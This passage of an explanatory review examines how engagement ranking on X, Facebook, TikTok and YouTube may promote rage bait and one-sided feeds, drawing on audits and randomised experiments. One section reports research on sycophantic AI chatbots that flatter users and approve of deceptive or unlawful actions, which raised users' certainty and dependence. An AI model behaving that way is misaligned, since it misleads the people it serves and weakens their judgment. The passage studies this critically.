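People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking tended to promote posts that conflicted with those values. The average correlation between users' values and the posts it promoted was weak but clearly negative, at −0.15. Participants had partly noticed this, since Democrats rated the feed a poorer match for their values than Republicans did, but both groups overestimated the match. A second study, planned in advance, found the same gap between the parties, with correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

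Epstein and colleagues propose that replies drive the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but some of their replies are arguments. For example, a Democrat replies to a post that offends her. The model counts her reply as a sign of interest and shows her more posts like it, and she replies to those too. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded reactions, but X's 2023 code gave them far more weight than likes, so a few arguments could outweigh many likes.

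The data on this point are limited. Over 24 hours, the researchers recorded 961 usable reactions from 149 people. If 6.8 percent of those were replies, the finding about replies is based on roughly 65 replies, divided between two parties. The researchers say they have not tested the mechanism causally and that this should be done with more data.

The gap between the parties could also have a simpler explanation. The ranking most strongly promoted tradition, conformity and security, which Schwartz groups under "conservation", and demoted caring and concern for others. If Republicans tend to prioritise tradition and security more than Democrats do, a ranking that favoured those values for every user would suit Republicans better, even if Democrats never replied to posts. This explanation also fits the researchers' finding that the posts with the most reactions across X matched Republicans'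 values better than Democrats'. Epstein said in an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that X might have more right-wing content or Democrats might be more ready to argue, and declined to choose between the two explanations.

A clash of values is also different from hostility. A courteous post about respecting one's elders counts as a mismatch for a reader who ranks tradition last, and a savage attack on Republicans may match a Democrat's values well. The study therefore supports the idea that the ranking promotes what people argue with, but it does not measure rage bait, despite the headlines. Likes and reposts, which made up over 90 percent of the reactions, went mostly to posts that matched people's values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university's AI institute,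 therefore goes beyond the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

The 2022 toxicity experiment suggests that people's reactions did not quickly change their feeds. People whose extension hid toxic posts could not react to them. If the platforms had been learning quickly from each user, they should have started sending these people fewer toxic posts, but ProMarket reports that they sent as many as before. Six weeks may have been too short, or the models may have relied on older records and on the behaviour of similar users. X's current model, which works from a user's recent actions, might respond faster.

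### The claim of a tenfold cut in rage bait

Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, made his August statement about the boost for friends' posts in reply to this study. He called the reply predictor the largest cause of people seeing rage bait, and said X had known that angry replies led to people seeing more of it. He said the July boost had cut rage bait about tenfold.

The admission is stronger evidence than the boast because it came from someone who had run the product and had access to data that outsiders lack. That person confirmed that the model was learning from angry replies and that the feed got worse as a result. Epstein and colleagues could only infer this mechanism from a few dozen replies. The admission doesn't undermine their finding, because they collected their data almost two years before the change.

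Bier gave no data for the tenfold figure. 404 Media published the statement, but X did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. To assess the figure, a reader would need to know what X counted as rage bait, over what period, and whether the count covered all users or a test group.

thezvi informally measured the change in one For You feed by having an AI model count the sources of the first 300 posts. Followed accounts supplied 37 percent of them after the July change, up from 27 percent in April. Strangers' share therefore fell from 73 to 63 percent, or by about one-seventh. If rage bait had made up a constant fraction of strangers' posts, it would also have fallen by about one-seventh, far less than nine-tenths.

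The true fall could be larger, because friends' posts may have mainly displaced posts that ranked highly because they were expected to draw replies. One user who followed more than 4,000 accounts reported that every post now came from a mutual follow, and a tenfold drop in strangers' provocations is easy to believe for that user. Engadget's reporter described a different experience with their own feed. None of these people measured anger. X could settle the matter by publishing a comparison between users who received the boost and a random group who did not.

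Friends can post hostile things too, and the boost applies regardless of tone, so it would help a rant by Tom about Republicans as much as his news. Ruth might then see fewer strangers insulting her and more friends insulting the other party. Counting only the posts that made her angry enough to argue would make this change look like an improvement.

Favouring friends is also an indirect way to deal with angry replies. thezvi suggests a more direct way: Grok would read each reply and judge whether its writer was glad to have seen the post. X could then rank welcome posts higher and the others lower. X would much less often treat an argument as a conversation, but it would also rank an accurate report of bad news lower if readers replied in distress.

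### How authors learn what spreads

People who post see the same likes and replies that the ranking model uses. A gardening account might post nine tips on pruning and one complaint that people who lay plastic grass should be ashamed. If the tips get a dozen likes each and the complaint gets 400 replies, that response could lead even a gardener who isn't cynical to write another complaint.

William Brady and colleagues tested this kind of learning in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets and found that people who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. As in the older studies of sharing, the feedback may not have caused the change, because events that make a person angrier may also make the audience more approving. The researchers therefore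 ran two experiments, with 240 people in total, in which they controlled the feedback. Participants again moved towards the kind of post that earned approval.

People who post probably differ a great deal in how they respond to engagement. Mummalaneni (2026) estimates the effect of extra engagement on individual users of a social media platform. Most did not significantly change their behaviour, but some spent much more time on the platform, posted more and reacted more to other people's posts. A small responsive group could still change what everyone reads if its members write a large share of the posts. The result is about how much people post, not whether they become angrier.

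The blogger thezvi, a heavy user of X, writes that going viral there requires provoking many people into responding. The few times thezvi managed it, doing so always involved being "at least a little bit toxic" and leaving readers room to object. Long, careful posts drew few likes. This is one person's experience, but it shows how an author can learn which posts the ranking favors without seeing its code.

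Authors can also pick up hostility from what they read, without being rewarded for it. In the toxicity experiment, participants who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts that were significantly less toxic, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote. The ranking rewarded their posts as before, so the most likely explanations are that people copy the tone around them or that the participants had fewer insults to answer. In either case, a calmer feed would also reduce the hostility in what its readers post for others.

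Money strengthens the incentive to post hostile content. When X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in 2023, it based the payments on advertisements shown among the replies to their posts, so a post that started a fight could earn more than one that people enjoyed without replying. In late 2024 it switched to paying for engagement by its paying subscribers, so payments no longer depended directly on replies but still depended on reactions. Payment also changes who takes part, because someone who earns a living from arguments has a reason to keep starting them, perhaps on subjects they don't care about, after an angry person would have calmed down and stopped.

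AI makes it faster to find provocative posts by trial and error. Writing twenty provocations about plastic grass used to take an evening, but a language model can do it in seconds. An account can post them all, keep the version that draws the most replies and ask the model for twenty more like it, without anyone understanding why that version makes people angry. According to Mick's reading of the public code, X automatically checks for "llm slop", meaning AI-written replies, under the posts of big accounts and labels the offender for 30 days. This indicates that X considers machine-written replies a nuisance, but it doesn't show how much rage bait is now written by machines.

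Mick reports that the same code keeps any post X has labelled as an insult aimed at people out of the For You feeds of users who don't follow its author. This lowers the reward for crude abuse. But an author who wants strangers to reply has good reason to write something provocative that isn't quite an insult, such as a wrong answer to a question people care about.

### Why short experiments can miss changes in supply

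If authors adapt to ranking, the usual experiments will miss part of its effect. Researchers keep asking whether a ranked feed changes its readers' beliefs. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they should also ask how years of ranking change the messages available to everyone. Under engagement ranking, some kinds of message spread, their authors learn from the success, and the supply gradually shifts. Clementson's argument is about misinformation, but it applies equally to hostility.

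An experiment that changes the feed for a small share of users can't measure what authors would write if the whole platform changed, even if it is perfectly run and lasts a year. Suppose researchers give 2,000 people a calmer feed and leave 2,000 others with the usual one. An author with half a million readers loses, at most, the reactions of a few people in the calmer group, and will never notice. Both feeds therefore draw on the same stock of posts, written by people who are still responding to the old rewards, and the experiment measures only the effect of selecting differently from that stock.

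This is why, in Clementson's view, weak or mixed results on persuasion are compatible with serious harm. An experiment may find that a newest-first feed leaves people's attitudes unchanged, but the posts in that feed come from people who have learned from the ranked one. Milli and colleagues raise the same problem about their own baseline. If people had already learned from Twitter's ranking to write angrier tweets, the newest-first feed was angrier too, and the difference of 0.47 SD understates the ranking's effect over the years. The ranking also influences the newest-first feed because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

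The argument has a serious weakness because its supporters can explain away any null result by saying that the real damage happened earlier and to everyone. It also includes no estimate of how much damage ranking did. Politicians and news outlets had reasons to attack their opponents long before feeds were ranked, and elections, wars and rival media also change their tone. The European parties that told Facebook they had moved towards attacks after 2018 come closest to direct testimony, but they were describing their own behaviour to the company whose rules they disliked.

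Better evidence requires changes that affect authors as well as readers. A platform could introduce a new ranking in some countries or language communities before others, then compare what people in each place write over the following months. Authors who got the new ranking first would face new rewards from nearly all of their readers. X's change of July 2026 altered those rewards across the platform at a known date, so even a simple count of angry posts written before and after it would be informative, if X counted everything people posted and not only what its feed showed.

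## Why feeds confirm what users already believe

Replies can bring Ruth posts that offend her, but likes and reposts are far more common. Epstein and colleagues found that people give these mostly to posts that match their own values. A model that learns from likes will tend to predict that Ruth wants more posts praising the Democrats' health plan.

Audits published in 2025 and 2026 partly support the claim that feeds show users views they already hold. TikTok's feed began to reflect a user's politics within about a day, but the slant then stopped increasing. X's ranking favoured the views of right-leaning accounts but not those of left-leaning ones. Much of the sorting also happens before any ranking, when people choose whom to follow and which platform to use.

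### Three routes to agreeable posts

People mostly follow accounts they like, so even a newest-first feed can be one-sided. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of following during the 2022 US midterm elections. They created 20 automated Twitter accounts that each started by following one Senate candidate and followed more accounts every day. The accounts never liked or posted anything, so Twitter could infer their politics only from whom they followed. Among the 18 accounts with complete data, the politics of the accounts they followed best predicted the slant of their feeds. Ranking added a small shift to the right for every group.

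Platforms also influence whom people follow. Half of the automated accounts accepted Twitter's suggestions, and the other half followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. The accounts that accepted Twitter's suggestions ended up with less politically uniform networks than the others.

Friends now supply only a small part of many feeds. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, looked at the top four posts in users' feeds on five platforms and found that fewer than one in five came from people the users knew. The other two routes matter more when most posts come from strangers.

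The ranking software uses two records to predict what a user will like. One is the user's own clicks, likes and viewing time, and the other is the same data for people with similar tastes. Suppose Ruth has never reacted to a post about nuclear power, but thousands of people who like the same posts as she does have also liked posts against a new reactor. The software represents users and posts as lists of numbers, so it will place those posts close to Ruth and may show them to her. It can do this without any concept of a Democrat, and it can show Ruth her party's usual position on a subject before she has formed her own view.

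### How a slight preference can grow

Suppose Ruth reacts to 12 of every 100 agreeable posts and 10 of every 100 disagreeable ones. Her first feed has 100 posts, half of each kind, so she reacts to 6 agreeable posts and 5 disagreeable ones. A simple program then divides the next 100 posts in the same ratio, 6 to 5, which makes about 55 of them agreeable. Ruth now reacts to more agreeable posts partly because she has seen more of them, but the program treats this as further evidence of her taste.

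Each round multiplies the ratio of agreeable to disagreeable posts by 12/10, so after n rounds:

**agreeable posts ÷ disagreeable posts = (12/10)ⁿ**

The table shows the number of agreeable posts per 100 in this feed and in two variations.

| Feed | Nothing stops the loop | 20 places reserved, 10 for each kind | Ruth also argues with 3 in 100 disagreeable posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 50 | 50 |
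| 2nd | 55 | 54 | 48 |
| 5th | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| 10th | 84 | 65 | 33 |
| 20th | 97 | 66 | 18 |

Ruth's taste is the same throughout the first column. The program goes wrong because it counts total reactions. If it divided them by the number of posts of each kind it showed, the rates would stay at 12 percent and 10 percent, and the feed would stay at about 55 agreeable posts.

X's model predicts a probability for each post, but X then sorts the posts by score instead of dividing the places in the feed among them. If every agreeable post had a 12 percent chance of a reaction and every disagreeable one had a 10 percent chance, sorting would immediately fill the whole feed with agreeable posts. The chances for real posts vary much more than that, so a funny post by a Republican can outrank a dull one by a Democrat in a Democrat's feed.

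The reserved places in the second column are a form of exploration, showing users some posts outside their known tastes to find out whether they like them. In this example, exploration holds the feed at about 66 agreeable posts. A cap of 60 agreeable posts would stop the loop there. X's variety rules are weaker because they limit only posts by the same author and posts on nearly the same subject, so they would allow posts by fifty Democrats on fifty different subjects.

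In the last column, Ruth argues with three more of the posts she disagrees with, which brings her reactions to 13 in 100, and the feed gradually shows her more of her opponents' posts. The same loop can therefore produce either of the critics' complaints, depending on a difference of one reaction per hundred posts. On X, fewer arguments may be enough to shift the feed towards her opponents, since a reply has a larger weight than a like.

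### What Facebook's ranking added

Early research on Facebook tried to separate the effect of users' choices from the effect of ranking by measuring each stage between sharing and clicking. According to Facebook (2015), 29.5 percent of the hard news that people's friends shared cut across ideological lines, compared with 28.9 percent of the hard news people saw in their feeds and 24.9 percent of what they clicked on. Ranking seemed to reduce the share of opposing news by 0.6 percentage points, and users' choices about what to click seemed to reduce it by another 4.

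González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the exercise with aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They used an index that is 0 when liberals and conservatives get their news from the same sources and 1 when they share none. Segregation was high in the political news users could have seen, higher in what they saw after ranking and higher again in what they reacted to. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had only conservative readers, and liberals had no equivalent.

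Solomon Messing, a co-author of the 2015 study, objected in a letter to Science, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). The increase after ranking appeared when the researchers treated each website as a single source, but not when they classified each page separately. The two methods differ greatly for a site such as YouTube. If Ruth's friends link to liberal videos there and her uncle's friends link to conservative ones, a count by website records both groups as using the same politically moderate source.

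Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer replied that the average combines opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in posts from users and pages but greatly reduced it in posts from Facebook groups. Messing acknowledges this in a longer account, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), and puts the overall difference at about zero. Messing has the stronger argument about the average, since González-Bailón and colleagues had themselves warned that counting by website understates segregation. But even if the average effect is zero, someone who belongs to no groups still gets a more one-sided feed.

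No measurement of this kind can fully separate users' choices from Facebook's influence. The news that users could have seen came from friends, pages and groups, some of which Facebook had recommended, and the ranking had learned from users' earlier clicks. If Ruth follows a columnist because the feed kept showing her the columnist's posts, a study will count all later posts from that columnist as her choice. The figures are also old. Facebook has since filled much more of the feed with posts from accounts users don't follow, so whom people follow now explains less of what they see.

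### Test accounts on TikTok

Researchers can hold user behaviour constant by running accounts with software that follows set rules. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 such experiments over 27 weeks. Most of the accounts spent one day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party or attacked the other, then six days watching what TikTok recommended. Across more than 280,000 recommendations, both Democratic and Republican accounts received more videos favourable to their side than a control group with no political history.

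Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more like-minded content than Democratic ones. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content from the other side than Republican ones did, most of it attacks on Democrats. Differences in likes, views and other measures of popularity didn't explain either gap.

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), a preprint, reports that like-minded content increased over time. The researchers started new accounts every week, so the increase is mainly a difference between accounts created early in the campaign and accounts created near the election, and it isn't clear evidence of the feedback loop. Within a single account's week, political content jumped after the first day and then declined, though it stayed well above the control group's level.

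In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues studied the loop more closely, using 68 simulated American users in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model checked whether each video matched the account's interest and opinion. If it did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. The account skipped nearly everything else after a second or two.

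Accounts that had started with 25 videos on one side of US politics soon received feeds that were about 60 to 80 percent political videos, nearly all of them matching the account's side. The proportions then stayed steady for two weeks, with no drift towards either party, apart from two dips near the end of the third and sixth days. In each dip, the share of relevant videos fell to about 20 percent before recovering, which the researchers interpret as exploration.

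The pattern was different for vaccines, climate change and the flat-earth theory. All the accounts in this group also liked any cooking videos they came across, and these gradually displaced videos on the other three subjects. The accounts interested in climate change saw six videos about it in total. Cooking videos are popular, but vaccine videos are too, so the researchers doubt that popularity alone explains the difference. TikTok may be limiting videos on subjects that attract misinformation.

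Real people are less consistent than these accounts. Someone who votes Republican may watch a Democrat's video out of curiosity, or a relative may borrow the phone. The share of matching political videos the accounts saw is therefore closer to what TikTok's most predictable users see than to what a typical user sees.

The two audits differ on which party TikTok favours. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four accounts that liked political videos from both sides equally, and roughly 85 to 90 percent of the political videos those accounts received leaned left. The researchers suggest that news events at the time may explain the skew. A partisan skew measured during one campaign therefore does not reliably predict the skew in the next.

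### Test accounts on X and YouTube

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. They gave each account an invented age, home town and political outlook, and used the language model GPT-4o to choose what such a person would like or follow. Every account used both the ranked For You feed and the newest-first Following feed. The table shows how much more or less often each kind of post appeared in the ranked feed.

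| Kind of post | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

These are relative changes. Across all accounts, right-leaning posts made up 14.9 percent of the newest-first feed and about 18 percent of the ranked one.

For right-leaning accounts, the ranking added posts from their own side and removed posts from the other, as the charge that feeds favor agreement predicts. For left-leaning accounts, it added posts from their opponents but no more from their allies. This fits the finding by Epstein and colleagues that X's ranking suited Republicans' values better. As in the 2023 audit, strangers' posts may account for much of the difference, and the results describe X's old ranking model. The accounts were also new.

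YouTube's effect seems milder. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) studied real users. Each participant started at an assigned video and clicked through 20 sets of recommendations while a browser extension recorded them, according to the 2022 abstract quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Further results on YouTube radicalization* (2022). By the end, liberals and conservatives were receiving slightly different recommendations.

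Brown and colleagues conclude that YouTube users are in mild echo chambers, mainly because of their own behaviour. The software recommended videos similar to the one on screen, and the range of opinion narrowed as people kept clicking. It moved everyone, including liberals, towards moderately conservative videos, but didn't lead them to ever more extreme ones.

A one-sided feed doesn't necessarily make people more divided. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* notes that political attitudes didn't change when researchers reduced the number of like-minded posts on Facebook. Experiments with artificial filter bubbles on a YouTube-like site had limited effects on opinions. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) presents a model in which showing two groups only each other's posts can drive their behaviour further apart than showing each group only its own.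 The result depends on whether people read posts for their content or for what they reveal about the people who wrote them.

### Choosing a platform

People can also find agreement by moving to a different app. Mohsen Mosleh, Jennifer Allen and David Rand analysed nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, collected from seven platforms in January 2024. They compared each post only with others by the same user, so famous accounts didn't distort the result. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* that engagement generally followed the platform's dominant leaning. Right-leaning news drew more reactions on Truth Social, Gab and GETTR, and left-leaning news drew more on Bluesky, Mastodon and LinkedIn.

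Mastodon is the most informative case because it shows posts newest first instead of ranking them by engagement. Its users still reacted more to news from their side, so this preference can exist without such ranking. A platform that ranks posts by engagement would build on it.

The pattern has exceptions. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares six platforms during the 2020 and 2024 elections. It divides each political group's share of engagement by its share of the links posted. If left-leaning sources supplied 20 percent of the links and drew 30 percent of the engagement, the ratio would be 1.5. Left-leaning sources drew more than their share on Reddit, where most users lean left, but also on Twitter in 2024, after its users had shifted to the right. On YouTube, right-leaning sources had the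 advantage in 2020 and left-leaning ones had it in 2024. A single outlet can affect such totals. Fox News alone drew 49 percent of the engagement in the YouTube data for 2020.

The evidence that audiences have separated is stronger. Bluesky's users lean strongly left and Truth Social's far right. Di Martino and colleagues found that the combined users of Twitter and Bluesky in 2024 had a mix of political leanings similar to that of Twitter's users alone in 2020. People who once shared a platform seem to have spread across two, although the researchers call this comparison qualitative.

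*Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) similarly reports that on disputed subjects, the minority position was consistently less common, often by a wide margin. If Ruth moved to Bluesky, even a random selection of its political posts would mostly agree with her. A new ranking formula could do little to change that, because it can only promote posts that users have written.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

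AI chatbots often agree with users or flatter them too much, a related problem that researchers call "sycophancy." Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate or compare answers, then making the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the chatbot will tell them so more often.

Feeds and chatbots both learn from approval, but a feed selects agreeable content while a chatbot writes it. If Ruth thinks her sister ruined Thanksgiving on purpose, X probably has no post that takes her side, but a chatbot can write a reply that does in seconds and adapt to whatever she says next. A feed, however, can show her hundreds of people who share her politics, which may persuade her that most people do.

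Anger also affects the two differently. An angry reply can raise a post's score on X, but someone annoyed by a chatbot's answer will probably rate it badly. Chatbot training therefore lacks the accidental brake shown in the last column of Ruth's table. In this respect it is closer to ranking by stated preferences, which removed many of the opponents' posts in the Twitter audit.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading AI models. The models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one design, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants read about a personal conflict, imagined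 themselves in it, and saw a response from either a sycophantic model or one that was critical but polite. In another, participants interacted with the chatbot.

A single interaction with the sycophantic model made people less willing to repair the conflict. They also became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right (Stanford University, 2026). Yet they trusted this model more, and 13 percent more of them said they would use it again (Fortune, 2026). A company that trains its models on user approval therefore has a reason to keep them sycophantic.

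In the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers looked for an explanation in the models' answers and found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. But where the alternative was a critical model, part of the gap may be because criticism made people more willing to apologise, not because flattery made them less willing. Participants also reported their intentions, which may differ from what they later did.

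In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. After brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme attitudes and were more certain of them. They preferred such chatbots and didn't notice the bias. The researchers think attitudes became more extreme because the chatbot presented one-sided facts, and that people enjoyed the conversations because it validated their views.

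Neither group of researchers measured feeds, so their results can't show that an agreeable feed has the same effects. A feed can also leave out the other side's facts, but it mixes political posts with holiday photos and recipes, and Ruth doesn't ask it to judge whether she is right.

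## Experiments that switch the algorithm on or off

Audits can show what a feed contains but not whether it changes anyone's mind. To test this, researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds and surveyed them weeks or months later. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, turning off the ranking left political attitudes almost unchanged. On X in 2023, turning it on moved people's views on current politics in a conservative direction, and turning it off did not move them back. Affective polarisation did not measurably change in any of these experiments.

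### Three experiments during the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) let a team of academics test changes to its feeds on users who had agreed to take part. The company could reject a proposed design on legal, privacy or practical grounds but could not block results, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Three experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December, each with a control group that kept the usual ranked feed.

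Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a newest-first feed to randomly chosen users from samples of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. These users spent about a fifth less time on the platform than people who kept the ranked feed (37 percent more than the average US user, compared with 73 percent more). On Facebook, uncivil posts in the feed fell by 43 percent, which supports the claim that ranking favours hostility. But posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, presumably because Facebook's ranking had been pushing those sources down.

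*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, which removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group within a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users. Political news in these feeds fell by more than half. Most political news on Facebook reached people through reshares, so the group lost reliable reports along with dubious ones and knew less about the news afterwards.

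In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo chamber directly. For a random group of users, they moved down all posts, including nonpolitical ones, from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. They made the demotion as strong as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2 percent of what this group saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. The share from sources on the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, because much of the replacement material came from sources with no clear leaning. People in the group also reacted to a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

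| Change to the Facebook feed | Participants | Political content | Untrustworthy sources | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 | +15.2% | +68.8% | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 | Nearly −20% | −30.6% | No significant change |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 | Slightly lower | About −28% | No significant change |

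These null results are fairly precise. The blogger tecunningham (2023), who compiled them with Solomon Messing and Dean Eckles, puts all three estimates for affective polarisation below 0.03 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.03 SD. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. They also tested particular groups, such as strong partisans and people who saw a lot of politics, and none of their 272 comparisons was significant.

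### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed its ranking while the experiments were running. Around the election, it introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* describes them as an effort to slow viral content and moderate inflammatory posts more heavily. The control group was supposed to represent Facebook's normal ranking, but for much of the experiment it saw a cleaner feed than usual.

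Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues' paper on newest-first feeds had not reported the measures. Using another dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent from early November 2020 to early March 2021. They argued that this could account for a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

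Guess and colleagues found that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. If the emergency measures had cut the number of these posts in the ranked feed by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the difference under normal ranking would have been roughly 22 percent. For every 100 such posts in the newest-first feed, the ranked feed would have shown about 78 without the measures, instead of 59. The correction could be smaller, since the drop began about 40 days into the 91-day experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

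Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues did not think this was enough, because the system had changed during the experiment. The journal Science published their letter in September 2024 with an editorial by its editors, Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. The argument has since widened to the whole partnership. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures, and that academics who rely on a company's classifiers produce findings that others can't replicate.

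The emergency measures limit what the null results on attitudes show, though they don't overturn them. Nyhan and colleagues measured attitudes in surveys that began on 4 November, when the emergency ranking was already in place. The experiments therefore compare altered feeds with a feed that Meta had deliberately calmed. Nobody knows whether attitudes would have differed more in a comparison with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month.

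The newest paper from the project, published in July 2026, has the same problem. For three months, Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues filtered the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users to remove posts by sources that had repeatedly spread falsehoods. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70 percent, yet none of ten outcomes changed on either platform, including polarisation and belief in false claims. According to the University of Technology Sydney's article *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), this meant removing about 3 of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, so for most people the experiment took away something they hardly ever saw. The people who saw the most posts from these sources didn't change measurably either, though the estimates for them are less precise.

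### A copy of YouTube

Researchers who build their own platform avoid the risk of a company changing the ranking. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each video after the first from four recommendations. Either two or three of the four recommendations, depending on the participant's group, shared the slant of the video they had just watched. The videos and recommendations came from YouTube.

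The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos chosen was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced recommendations. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the recommendations had only two significant effects on views of the issue, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The fourth experiment tested the idea that YouTube radicalises people by showing them increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed series that either grew more extreme or stayed at one level, and both kinds of series had the same effect on opinion.

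The survey could detect persuasion, because moderates who started with a conservative video sometimes ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The slant of the first video mattered more than the mix of recommendations that followed. But the two mixes differed by only one video in four, and participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. The site's recommendations also didn't use their viewing history, so they couldn't adapt to each person's tastes as YouTube's do over months.

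### Turning X's algorithm on

Participants in the Meta experiments had mostly used ranked feeds for years, so the researchers could only test removing the ranking. Researchers could test adding it on X, because in 2023 its users could choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first one, and some had chosen newest-first.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they used. About 76 percent used the ranked feed, the default, and 24 percent the newest-first one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. This created two experiments among the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Data from the 1,206 who had been using the newest-first feed let the researchers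 measure the effect of switching the algorithm on, and data from the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed let them measure the effect of switching it off.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (SD) | Algorithm switched off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
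| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current politics, combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are significant. About 25 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with about 20 percent of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample is too small to be sure.

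A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Conservative posts appeared about 20 percent more often in the ranked feed and liberal posts about 3 percent more often. Posts by political activists appeared 27 percent more often, and posts by news organisations 58 percent less often. Morosini and colleagues ran test accounts on X the following year and also found that the ranking added right-leaning posts to the feeds of both sides.

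The estimate of 0.12 SD is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21 SD. A sample of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.12 SD or more, and studies that can only just detect an effect tend to overstate it, so a larger repeat would probably find a smaller shift. The difference between switching on and switching off is harder to attribute to chance. If switching off had an equal and opposite effect, it would have moved the combined index by −0.12 SD, and the study would almost certainly have detected that in the larger group that switched off.

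Views on current events changed but affective polarisation did not, which the researchers suggest is because people's feelings about the parties are more settled. However, another experiment on X did shift those feelings by moving hostile posts up or down in the feed.

### Why switching off doesn't undo switching on

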